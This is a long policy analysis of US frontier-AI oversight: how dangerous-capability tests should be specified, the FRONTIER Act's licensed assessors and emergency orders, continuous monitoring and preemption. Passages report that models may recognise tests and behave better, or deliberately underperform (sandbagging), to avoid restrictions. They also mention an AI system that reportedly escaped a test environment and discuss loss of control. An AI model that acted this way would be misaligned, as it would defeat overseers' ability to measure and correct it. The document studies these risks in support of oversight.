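A criterion is uniform only if two competent testers who follow it would normally reach the same verdict. That requires six decisions, which the table illustrates with an invented rule.

| Decision | Invented rule on cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into a company network without human help |
| Test | 100 unpublished tasks, drawn at random from a government pool |
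| Effort | Safeguards off, standard tools, ten attempts per task |
| Threshold | Solving 50% of the tasks |
| Error margin | The model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 50% |
| Required response | Stronger safeguards and a retest before public release |

"Elicitation" is the testers' term for the work of drawing out what a model can do, including the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. Lawmakers could easily leave it out of a law because it looks like a technical detail.

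Suppose two testers use the same model, 100 tasks and 50% threshold, but the rule does not specify how many attempts the model gets. Tester A gives the model one attempt at each task. Tester B gives it ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On any one attempt, the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 30 easy tasks, a 20% chance of solving each of 30 harder ones, and no chance of solving the remaining 40.

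| Tasks | Chance per attempt | Expected solved by Tester A's method | Expected solved by Tester B's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 90% | 27 | 30 |
| 30 harder | 20% | 6 | 27 |
| 40 hardest | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **33** | **57** |

The harder tasks account for the difference. The model has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of failing one of them ten times in a row, so Tester B expects it to solve 89% of them. Tester A reports that the model is well below the threshold, while Tester B reports that it is above. Repeating the tests would not resolve this disagreement, because luck would usually move A's score by only about five points either way and B's by about three.

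Neither tester made a mistake. Ten attempts is realistic for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while one may be realistic if a failed break-in sets off an alarm. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which attacker it should guard against and set the testing effort to match.

The error margin can also determine whether a model passes. Suppose the model solves 44 of 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of all the break-ins the rule covers, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 54%. The model would pass under a rule that required proof of danger to stop it, but fail under one that required proof of safety. With the same score on 400 tasks, the interval would run from about 39% to 49%, and the model would pass under either rule. Larger tests therefore help safe models pass as well as catching dangerous ones, but they cost more.

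CAISI's guidance on this problem, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. The two can differ and need different calculations, as ExecutiveGov explained. A safety law should normally refer to the wider kind, since attackers will not limit themselves to the benchmark's questions. CAISI tested its statistical method on 22 models and three popular benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches. The method also estimates the difficulty of each question.

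Current proposals are least specific about the required response. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would fill this gap with a common hazard scale. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The precedents are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A scale is better than a single pass mark because a model slightly over a line should not be treated the same as one far beyond it. But biosafety levels rest on decades of experience with known organisms, while an AI scale would have to cover models that nobody has used yet.

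### How much legal weight a test can bear

A criterion can be uniform and still measure the wrong thing, which testers call a problem of validity. A model might write an excellent laboratory protocol without being much help to a novice who contaminates every sample. Measuring uplift directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, is closer to the real concern but slower and more expensive. NIST opened draft guidance on this, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to comment only in November. The Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that experts agree little about which risks matter most and how they would arise, a deeper difficulty that better statistics cannot resolve.

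Average scores can also mislead. A model that scores 50% might always solve the same half of the tasks, or it might solve every task half the time. The second model is more dangerous when an attacker can keep retrying, and less useful to a business that needs the right answer on the first try. Princeton researchers raised agents' reliability with NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

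Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum, as they did on the school mathematics test in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. Saturation matters less for a legal threshold than for a ranking, because a model that solves nearly every dangerous task has clearly crossed the threshold. But a saturated test cannot show how far past the threshold the model is, so it cannot help a regulator choose between mild and severe measures. A statute that named a particular benchmark would soon have this problem, so it would be safer for Congress to name the capability and let NIST replace the test.

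Real evaluators disagree too, as CAISI and others do over a standard software benchmark, and common guidance should narrow these disagreements. NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark tests (AI 800-2) and took comments until March 31, 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued its own best practices, which exclude safeguard testing, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Those limits are reasonable for a technical guide, but lawyers would argue mainly about how to interpret the results.

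The most awkward problem is that models sometimes recognise tests. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have found models remarking in their written reasoning that a situation looks artificial. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will get a better safety score than it deserves. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and so avoid restrictions. Testers can make scenarios more realistic and look for signs of recognition, but a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. A bad result is still informative, because if a model breaks into a server during a test, testers know it has that ability.

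The law should reflect this difference. A high score on a dangerous capability is a good reason to require more safeguards, but a low score alone is a poor reason to exempt a model from further scrutiny. A single score near the threshold should probably lead to a second test by a different tester rather than a ban. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what different audits can and cannot conclude. It also finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of a company's private information.

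Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If so, a legislature that waited for the methods to mature might wait indefinitely.

### Publishing criteria without publishing the questions

Cantwell wants transparent standards, and a company should know the rule it has to follow. But if the exact test questions are public, a developer can train its model to refuse them while still answering similar ones, and attackers can learn which problems matter.

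Most of this danger comes from the test tasks rather than the criteria, so the government could publish all six decisions in the table above with a few harmless sample tasks and keep the other tasks secret. NIST already works partly this way in a program that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program will start with models that handle images as well as text.

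Test questions are hard to keep secret because a tester normally sends queries for a closed model to the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. The tester therefore needs a copy of the weights, a binding promise that the developer will not keep the queries, or fresh questions each time. A new set of questions may be harder than the old one, but CAISI could use its estimates of question difficulty to adjust scores between versions.

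Companies also need a way to challenge a result they cannot inspect. A reviewer with security clearance could check the questions and scoring on the company's behalf, and the agency could publish questions once they were obsolete and harmless. This would be less open than an ordinary product standard but far more open than the White House framework.

### What a single review misses

Even a perfect test at release covers only the model as it was that day. Retraining can change the model, and giving it new tools can matter just as much. A model that can only write text might explain how to attack a network, but with a browser, a code editor and stored passwords, it might carry out the attack. Its weights would be the same, so a law that required retesting only for a "new model" would not apply.

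A review at release also comes too late to cover a model's use inside the company, as it would have for the Hugging Face break-in. A developer may use its best model for months to write software and run experiments before any customer sees it, often giving it broader access to sensitive systems than a customer would allow. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audits assess the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions.

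A safeguard that worked in testing may also fail later, even if the model stays the same, because people find new jailbreaks after release. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presented the proof as support for securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating.

### Fixed intervals, event triggers and telemetry

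Cantwell's word "continuous" could describe several arrangements with very different costs.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it catches best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Assessors review the developer on set dates | Slow changes that nobody reported | Anything between reviews |
| Event triggers | A listed event, such as a new tool or a serious incident, requires a report or retest | Known kinds of change | Changes that the company overlooks or calls minor |
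| Constant telemetry | Software records what models do and flags suspicious activity | Misbehavior in real use | Abilities nobody has used yet; copies running on other people's machines |

Fixed intervals are simple and hard to evade. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would report every six months. If a dangerous change is equally likely on any day, it will go unreviewed for three months on average, and sometimes for nearly six. That is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

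Event triggers are faster but depend on how the law defines an event. Suppose a model solves 35% of a set of dangerous tasks when assessors review it, and the law requires a retest after any update that adds five percentage points. Ten updates that each add two points would take the model to 55% without a retest. The law should instead require each update to be compared with the last version that assessors reviewed. The third update would then put the model six points above that version and trigger a retest.

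The company must therefore run at least a quick test after every update. Automated benchmarks make that affordable, and the more expensive testing with human experts can be held back until something triggers it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a section on estimating when a developer will reach higher risk tiers. Such forecasts could help assessors schedule a full review before a model becomes dangerous.

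Telemetry is the only one of the three that observes models while people use them. It can record, for example, how often an agent tries to open a system it has no permission to enter. It also helps with models that recognise tests, since real work contains no artificial clues for them to notice. But if a service handles a billion requests a day, a monitor that wrongly flags just one harmless request in a thousand will raise about a million false alarms daily.

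Sending all this data to the government would also let officials read people's private conversations. A better arrangement would leave the logs with the company, require it to report counts and serious incidents, and let examiners inspect samples under strict rules. Internal use is the easiest place to begin, because the users are the company's own staff and agents. Developers cannot collect telemetry from open-weight models that other people run, so the government would have to rely on testing those models before release.

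A sensible law would probably combine all three: automated monitoring every day, full tests after major changes, and a scheduled review in case the company missed something. The government would need far more staff to do its share. If six developers each made one change a month that required a full evaluation, CAISI would have to complete 72 evaluations a year. It completed about 40 in the 21 months between its first agreements and May 2026, so it would have to work roughly three times as fast.

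### Disclosing AI's role in building new models

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that asked the White House to publish its testing framework, has proposed a federal system that relies heavily on triggers. Its August blueprint calls for government examiners to test models and inspect each covered developer's safety practices from the outset. The examiners would judge whether the company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. This would close the gap in the Illinois law, under which a company can pass its audit with a weak framework. The government could also intervene in an emergency that existing standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review.

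Under the blueprint, federal standards could never fall below a level already set. This would help prevent a future administration from quietly weakening them. But it could make it hard to drop a test that turned out to measure nothing useful, unless the law distinguished between lowering a standard and correcting one.

In October the group proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). OpenAI had given a reason for concern in June, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If this continues, new models will arrive faster and a six-month review cycle will be even slower by comparison. An undetected flaw in the model doing the research could also affect the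 model it helps to build.

Cantwell's framework would require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" as an incident, after something had gone wrong. Disclosure of ordinary AI-assisted research could warn the government earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the disclosures to use metrics an auditor can check and to show how much human oversight remains. Companies would report material changes within four business days, the same deadline listed companies have for reporting major events to investors.

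The share of AI-written changes that a person reviews before they take effect would be a more useful metric than the share of code that AI writes. The latter is easy to count but reveals little about oversight, because a company might check every line. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a week to the software that trains the next model. If staff review 600 of them in January and 200 in June, oversight has weakened considerably even if nothing has gone wrong. A company might reasonably reply that its automated reviewers catch more errors than tired engineers do. An auditor could test that claim by planting known errors and counting how many each group finds.

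## The FRONTIER Act: licensed assessors, repeated reviews and emergency orders

Cantwell's framework has no legislative text, but a House bill had already set out a similar system in detail. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, government-licensed private assessors would review the largest developers at least every six months, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July. In November Trahan announced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

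### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state AI laws, according to the research institute LawAI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities persuaded her. In early June they published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which invites comment before a bill is introduced.

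The 269-page draft covered far more than frontier models, including AI education, fraud and the energy use of data centers. Much of it came from existing bipartisan bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it used text from the Young bill that would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

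Preemption drew the most opposition. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, this would have blocked a California law that makes AI companies disclose summaries of their training data, although that law has little to do with catastrophic risk. Some of the opposition came from Obernolte's fellow Republicans, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter".

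On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who had praised the June draft, wrote in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* that seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress. An incident that same week may have sped up the bill. Cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment.

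The July bill gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. It drops the $100 million a year that the June draft would have given CAISI, and the only money it provides is from fees to cover the cost of registering large developers. The Under Secretary would also have only 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, on licensing assessors, and on which changes to a model count as substantial. Each set of rules would need public notice and comment, which usually takes longer than 180 days for a new and contested subject.

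### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into three groups and adds duties at each step.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarise risks from internal use every three months; register every year |
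| Very large frontier developer | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO to assess continually whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

It is sensible to consider AI spending as well as revenue, because spending tracks a company's ability to build powerful models more closely than sales do. But a company must meet both criteria to move up a tier. A laboratory that had raised $15 billion from investors, spent $12 billion on training and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, even if it had the world's most capable model. It would not be required to have a framework, an audit or an assessment.

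The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds by rule but may not lower them. This makes sense for spending and revenue, since inflation and growth will push more companies over any fixed figure. It makes less sense for computation, because if better methods let developers build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, covering it would take a new act of Congress. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, which is odd because such advances are usually a reason to lower them.

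In the middle tier, an annual auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. In the top tier, the IVO also judges whether the framework is good enough, so it could object to a threshold as high as the 40% that Company B chose in the example on state laws.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Stolen weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so a developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face break-in would find it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report. However, the bill does not define loss of control.

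A violation of the reporting or assessment duties would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. By contrast, S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties in court if they opt in to receive the reports.

### The review cycle on a calendar

An IVO would decide how often to report on a developer, but it would have to report at least every six months. Each report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it or ask for changes before the government saw it. Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. In May, the developer gives the same model a web browser and access to stored passwords.

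| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO sends its report and recommends corrections | At least every six months |
| March 15 | The company tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | 14 days after the report |
| March 22 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether this is enough | 7 days after the company's answer |
| March 31 | The company sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted report | 30 days after the report |
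| June 5 | The IVO concludes that its March recommendations are no longer enough | None |
| June 12 | The IVO sends a supplemental report | 7 days after its conclusion |
| June 19 | The company answers | 7 days after the supplemental report |
| June 26 | The IVO gives a new opinion | 7 days after the answer |
| July 3 | The company sends the Under Secretary its response and the new opinion | 21 days after the supplemental report |
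| September 1 | The next regular report is due | Six months after March 1 |

This is much faster than waiting for the September review. It combines a fixed interval with an event trigger. Because the trigger compares the model's current state with the IVO's earlier finding, a company cannot easily avoid it by splitting one large change into many small ones.

The weak point is the period between the May update and June 5. The seven-day deadline runs from when the IVO reaches its conclusion, but the bill sets no deadline for the IVO to examine the update. The company must give the IVO any access it requests but need not tell it about every change. A transparency report would alert the IVO to a substantial change in a public model. For a model that only the company's staff use, the IVO would have to keep asking about changes or require notice in its contract.

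The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, see whether the company had made its corrections, or follow up an incident. This may be the bill's best protection against a lenient assessor, because the Under Secretary could apparently have a second IVO repeat the first one's work.

The bill is less clear about what happens if the IVO concludes on March 22 that the company's plan is inadequate. The company must describe its corrective actions and can be fined for lying about them, but the bill does not directly require it to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Commerce Secretary could stop the model only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A company whose safeguards were poor, but whose model posed no immediate danger, could therefore keep selling it while unfavorable reports accumulated. The Under Secretary's rules could fill this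 gap because they must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the bill does not list breaking those rules as a punishable violation.

The first report would also take years to arrive. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If they were ready on time and the first IVO got its licence at the end of that year, companies would have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO. The IVO would then have six months to report, so the first report would be due in mid-2029.

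### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the July bill, this means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists the same phrase among the June draft's definitions.

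The natural way to apply this is to multiply each possible benefit or harm by its probability and compare the totals. Suppose the only catastrophe to consider is an attack that kills 100,000 people, and the assessor values each life at $10 million, near the figures American regulators use. The attack would count as a loss of $1 trillion.

| Expected benefit of the model | Chance of the attack | Expected harm | Result |
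|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1% | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| $20 billion | 3% | $30 billion | Unacceptable |
| $200 billion | 10% | $100 billion | Acceptable |

The first two rows differ only in whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 3%, and no existing test can tell those apart. A benchmark can measure how many hacking tasks a model completes, but turning that into the probability of an attack requires guessing how many people would try, how good the defences are and what else might go wrong. Two honest assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

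The last row is more troubling. Most people would not accept a one-in-ten chance of 100,000 deaths in exchange for a very useful product, particularly if the people at risk were not the ones who benefited. But the criterion sets no limit on risk, so large enough benefits can justify any amount of it. Developers also know far more about their models' commercial prospects than an assessor does, and they have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

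Comparing totals can also let a company skip safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose the company in the last row could halve the chance of the attack by spending $1 billion on safeguards. This would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion, but the model already passes without them. A better rule would require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs, and would set a maximum level of risk that no benefit could justify exceeding.

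The sponsors had good reasons for including benefits. A rule that demanded no catastrophic risk would ban every frontier model, including those that help defenders find security holes or researchers develop vaccines. A fixed score would go out of date. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and they manage reasonably well without exact numbers. But they have trials comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, whereas nobody has data on how often frontier models cause catastrophes. In practice, an IVO would probably check whether the company's safeguards were as good as its competitors' and describe the result in the bill's language.

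### How uniform the tests would be

The bill requires an organisation that wants a licence to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it will keep them current, and the qualifications of its staff. The bill itself contains no list of tests. The Under Secretary, who may consult expert panels, must find every element of the plan adequate before granting the licence.

Two IVOs could therefore use different methods and both have government approval. If one allowed a model a single attempt at each dangerous task and the other allowed ten, a company would have a reason to hire the first.

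The Under Secretary could prevent this, because the bill calls for rules on the minimum requirements for assessments. These rules could fix the number of attempts, the tools, the threshold and the error margin for each major risk. The separate rules on frontier AI frameworks could also set a minimum standard, so that no company could choose a threshold as high as 40% for a dangerous biological task. But the bill would also allow rules that consist only of general statements about good practice. The licensing system guarantees that someone in government has looked at each IVO's method, but it doesn't guarantee that IVOs follow a common standard.

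Some variety in the tests would be useful, because if every assessor used the same benchmark, developers would train their models to do well on it and everyone would miss whatever it failed to measure. The best arrangement is probably a small set of compulsory tests with fixed methods, plus any others each IVO wants to add. The public could then compare companies on the compulsory tests, and assessors would still be free to look for new problems.

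### Private assessors: the case for and against

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". The practical argument for private assessors is that the government has too few testers and cannot match AI companies' salaries. An IVO could charge the developer, hire quickly, and subcontract specialised tasks such as biological tests, but would remain responsible for the results.

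Private assessors might also be harder to silence than CAISI, which paused its reports on officials' instructions. The bill would require each very large developer to publish its IVO's report within 30 days, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. An official who disliked the findings would have no obvious way to stop publication, although the Under Secretary could threaten the IVO's licence.

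The bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but its main income would come from that industry. Only a handful of companies would count as very large. If eight companies divided their business among four IVOs, the average IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Each company chooses its IVO, and the bill does not stop it from switching after a bad report.

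Like Illinois, the bill bans financial ties and result-based fees for a large developer's annual auditor, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. This is odd because the auditor has the simpler job. The Under Secretary's rules could be at least as strict, but Congress could easily have written the basic ban into both parts of the bill. Congress could also have the Under Secretary assign each company an IVO and pay it from a common fund that companies finance, so that they could not choose a lenient assessor.

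IVOs do have one strong incentive to be careful. If an IVO approves models that turn out to have unacceptable safeguards, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction. But this exception may encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness so that they can later point to the right one, which would make it hard for readers to find the warnings that matter.

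**Immunity.** A licensed IVO could be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if the IVO's "willful misconduct" caused death or serious physical injury. The bill defines that term by reference to a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents from the IVO until a court had resolved any motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's rules could not be liable at all.

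If a model caused a cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage but injured nobody, the victims could not sue the IVO, even if it had approved safeguards it knew were useless. They could still sue the developer, because the immunity covers only assessors.

Full liability could leave nobody willing to be an assessor, because a firm with $50 million in annual revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But lawsuits are one of the main reasons financial auditors are careful, and the bill removes nearly all of that pressure from assessors, who are paid by the companies they assess. A cap on damages, perhaps several times the IVO's annual fees, would keep some of the pressure without making the business uninsurable.

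Very large companies would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. That first IVO could be a small firm without the staff to serve them all. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. The best candidates have mostly worked for AI companies, which makes it harder to find people who are both competent and independent.

The sponsors evidently expected trouble with IVOs, since the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were. The White House accord may give some auditors experience first.

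The June draft included protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the July bill dropped them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants government examiners to do the testing, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no avenue for reporting violations. This slightly overstates the problem, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an engineer who knew that a company had hidden test results from its IVO might have no incident to report, and the bill would not protect the engineer from dismissal.

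### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without such a notice, and against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO.

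There are two stages.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable after a new finding |
| How to challenge it | A hearing at the Commerce Department | The federal district court in Washington |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

The Secretary would normally have to give a company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip both if the danger was too urgent. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse seven days after that decision unless a final order replaced it, and after 45 days in any case.

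The company would see all the information the Secretary relied on, which would be a big improvement on June, when the government withdrew Anthropic's models without publishing its evidence. However, the Secretary would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and decide whether the order was justified. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, there might never be ordinary court review. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, short enough for a provisional order to cover the whole period.

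The court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Judges applying this standard usually ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, without deciding whether they would have reached the same conclusion. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. A company could also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary would answer within 14 days.

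The Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the definition covers any model that poses a material risk today, even if the harm would take years to arrive. A court would probably expect more urgency, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add nothing, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period.

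The finding also doesn't have to be based on a published test. Before issuing a final order, officials must apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published, but the Secretary doesn't have to publish any. Officials don't weigh the model's benefits either, so a model could pass its IVO's review because it was extremely useful and still be subject to an emergency order.

Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum fine is twice the $5 million a day that the large developer in the S. 2938 example would gain by releasing its model early.

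An order would also cover later models that the company made by modifying the suspended one or training substantially on its outputs, so the company could not evade it by renaming a slightly altered copy. An order would be much less useful against open-weight models, because anyone who had already downloaded the model and was not working with the developer would be free to keep using it.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have a "kill switch", a technical means of shutting a model down. The July bill has no such requirement, so a company that had lost control of a model could receive a valid emergency order and be unable to obey it.

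### One federal route, even for the president

Section 8(l) would make these emergency orders the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a limit unless it expressly referred to the section. A company could ignore an unauthorised restriction and go straight to the federal court in Washington.

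The clause reads like a response to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under section 8, the government would have had to identify the danger, explain how Anthropic could fix it and tell Congress within three days. It could also have restricted the models directly, without relying on a doubtful reading of export law.

But the clause applies only if the government acts wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so export controls on ordinary national security grounds would remain available. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick referred to foreign military intelligence. An official who wanted to avoid section 8 could write a similar letter, not mention mass casualties, and argue that the purpose was to keep sensitive technology from foreign governments. The company could reply that this was a pretext, and the court would have to decide what had motivated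 the decision.

Section 8(l) would do even less about informal pressure. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The bill would make an unauthorised restriction unenforceable, but that request was already unenforceable, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue over such a request.

Congress can probably bind the president in this way. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president might still claim constitutional authority to act alone in a military emergency, and courts would be reluctant to interfere while it lasted. A president who wanted to stop a model could also tell the Commerce Secretary to issue an order, and replace a Secretary who refused. The clause would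 therefore mainly force the president to use a procedure with written reasons, a time limit and eventual access to a court.

### Preemption and Trahan's revised version

The July bill preempts fewer state laws than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers where these concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, set terms for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. California's public nuisance case against OpenAI would probably survive, as would the state's law on training data summaries.

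Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft, now supports the bill because of this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. However, the three areas cover most of what the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require. The preemption in the June draft would have expired after three years, but in the July version it has no end date.

The bill would also end state duties before their federal replacements took effect. If it became law on January 1, 2027, states would lose their powers that day, but large developers would not need a federal framework until January 2028, and the first IVO report might not appear until mid-2029. For the first year, a company could drop the framework that California now requires without breaking any federal rule. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement was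 in force.

The wording may also cause legal disputes. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations". California could argue that its duties are not new, because they have applied since January 2026, and the courts might take years to decide. The sponsors presumably meant to displace existing laws, since they would otherwise have had little reason to include "enforce".

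Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The most important change is that the new version does not preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Federal law would set a minimum, so Illinois, for example, could keep its own audit requirement. The revised bill still has a regulator in the Commerce Department, relies on IVOs rather than government testers, lets the government block dangerous models, and contains no binding federal safety standards.

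The revision removes the risk that a company would have neither state nor federal duties while the new system was being built. It also makes the lack of common standards less serious, because states could set stricter ones, though companies might then face different tests in different states. The July bill avoided that problem by making the federal government solely responsible for standards, but it did not require the government to write any.

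Trahan may have given up a good deal to get this. Obernolte had wanted a federal bill to include preemption, and he is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Hashim and colleagues reported that he and Trahan are still talking. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so Trahan will need fewer Republican votes in the House. But the bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and his officials have sought preemption.

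## Waiting periods before release: the AI Safety Board bill, the Senate draft and the companies' proposals

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would review the largest developers on a schedule, so a new model could go on sale months before anyone outside the company had judged its safeguards. Other proposals would make the company wait while someone tests the model. They differ on how long the company would have to wait and whether a bad result could stop the release.

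### The AI Safety Board bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill from Senate Democrats, would give an AI Safety Board 45 days to review a frontier model before release. On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, the outcome is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

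Cruz was negotiating a different AI bill at the time and said he wanted one that both parties could support, which probably explains at least part of his objection. Other Republican leaders doubted that Congress should act at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could police themselves and that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

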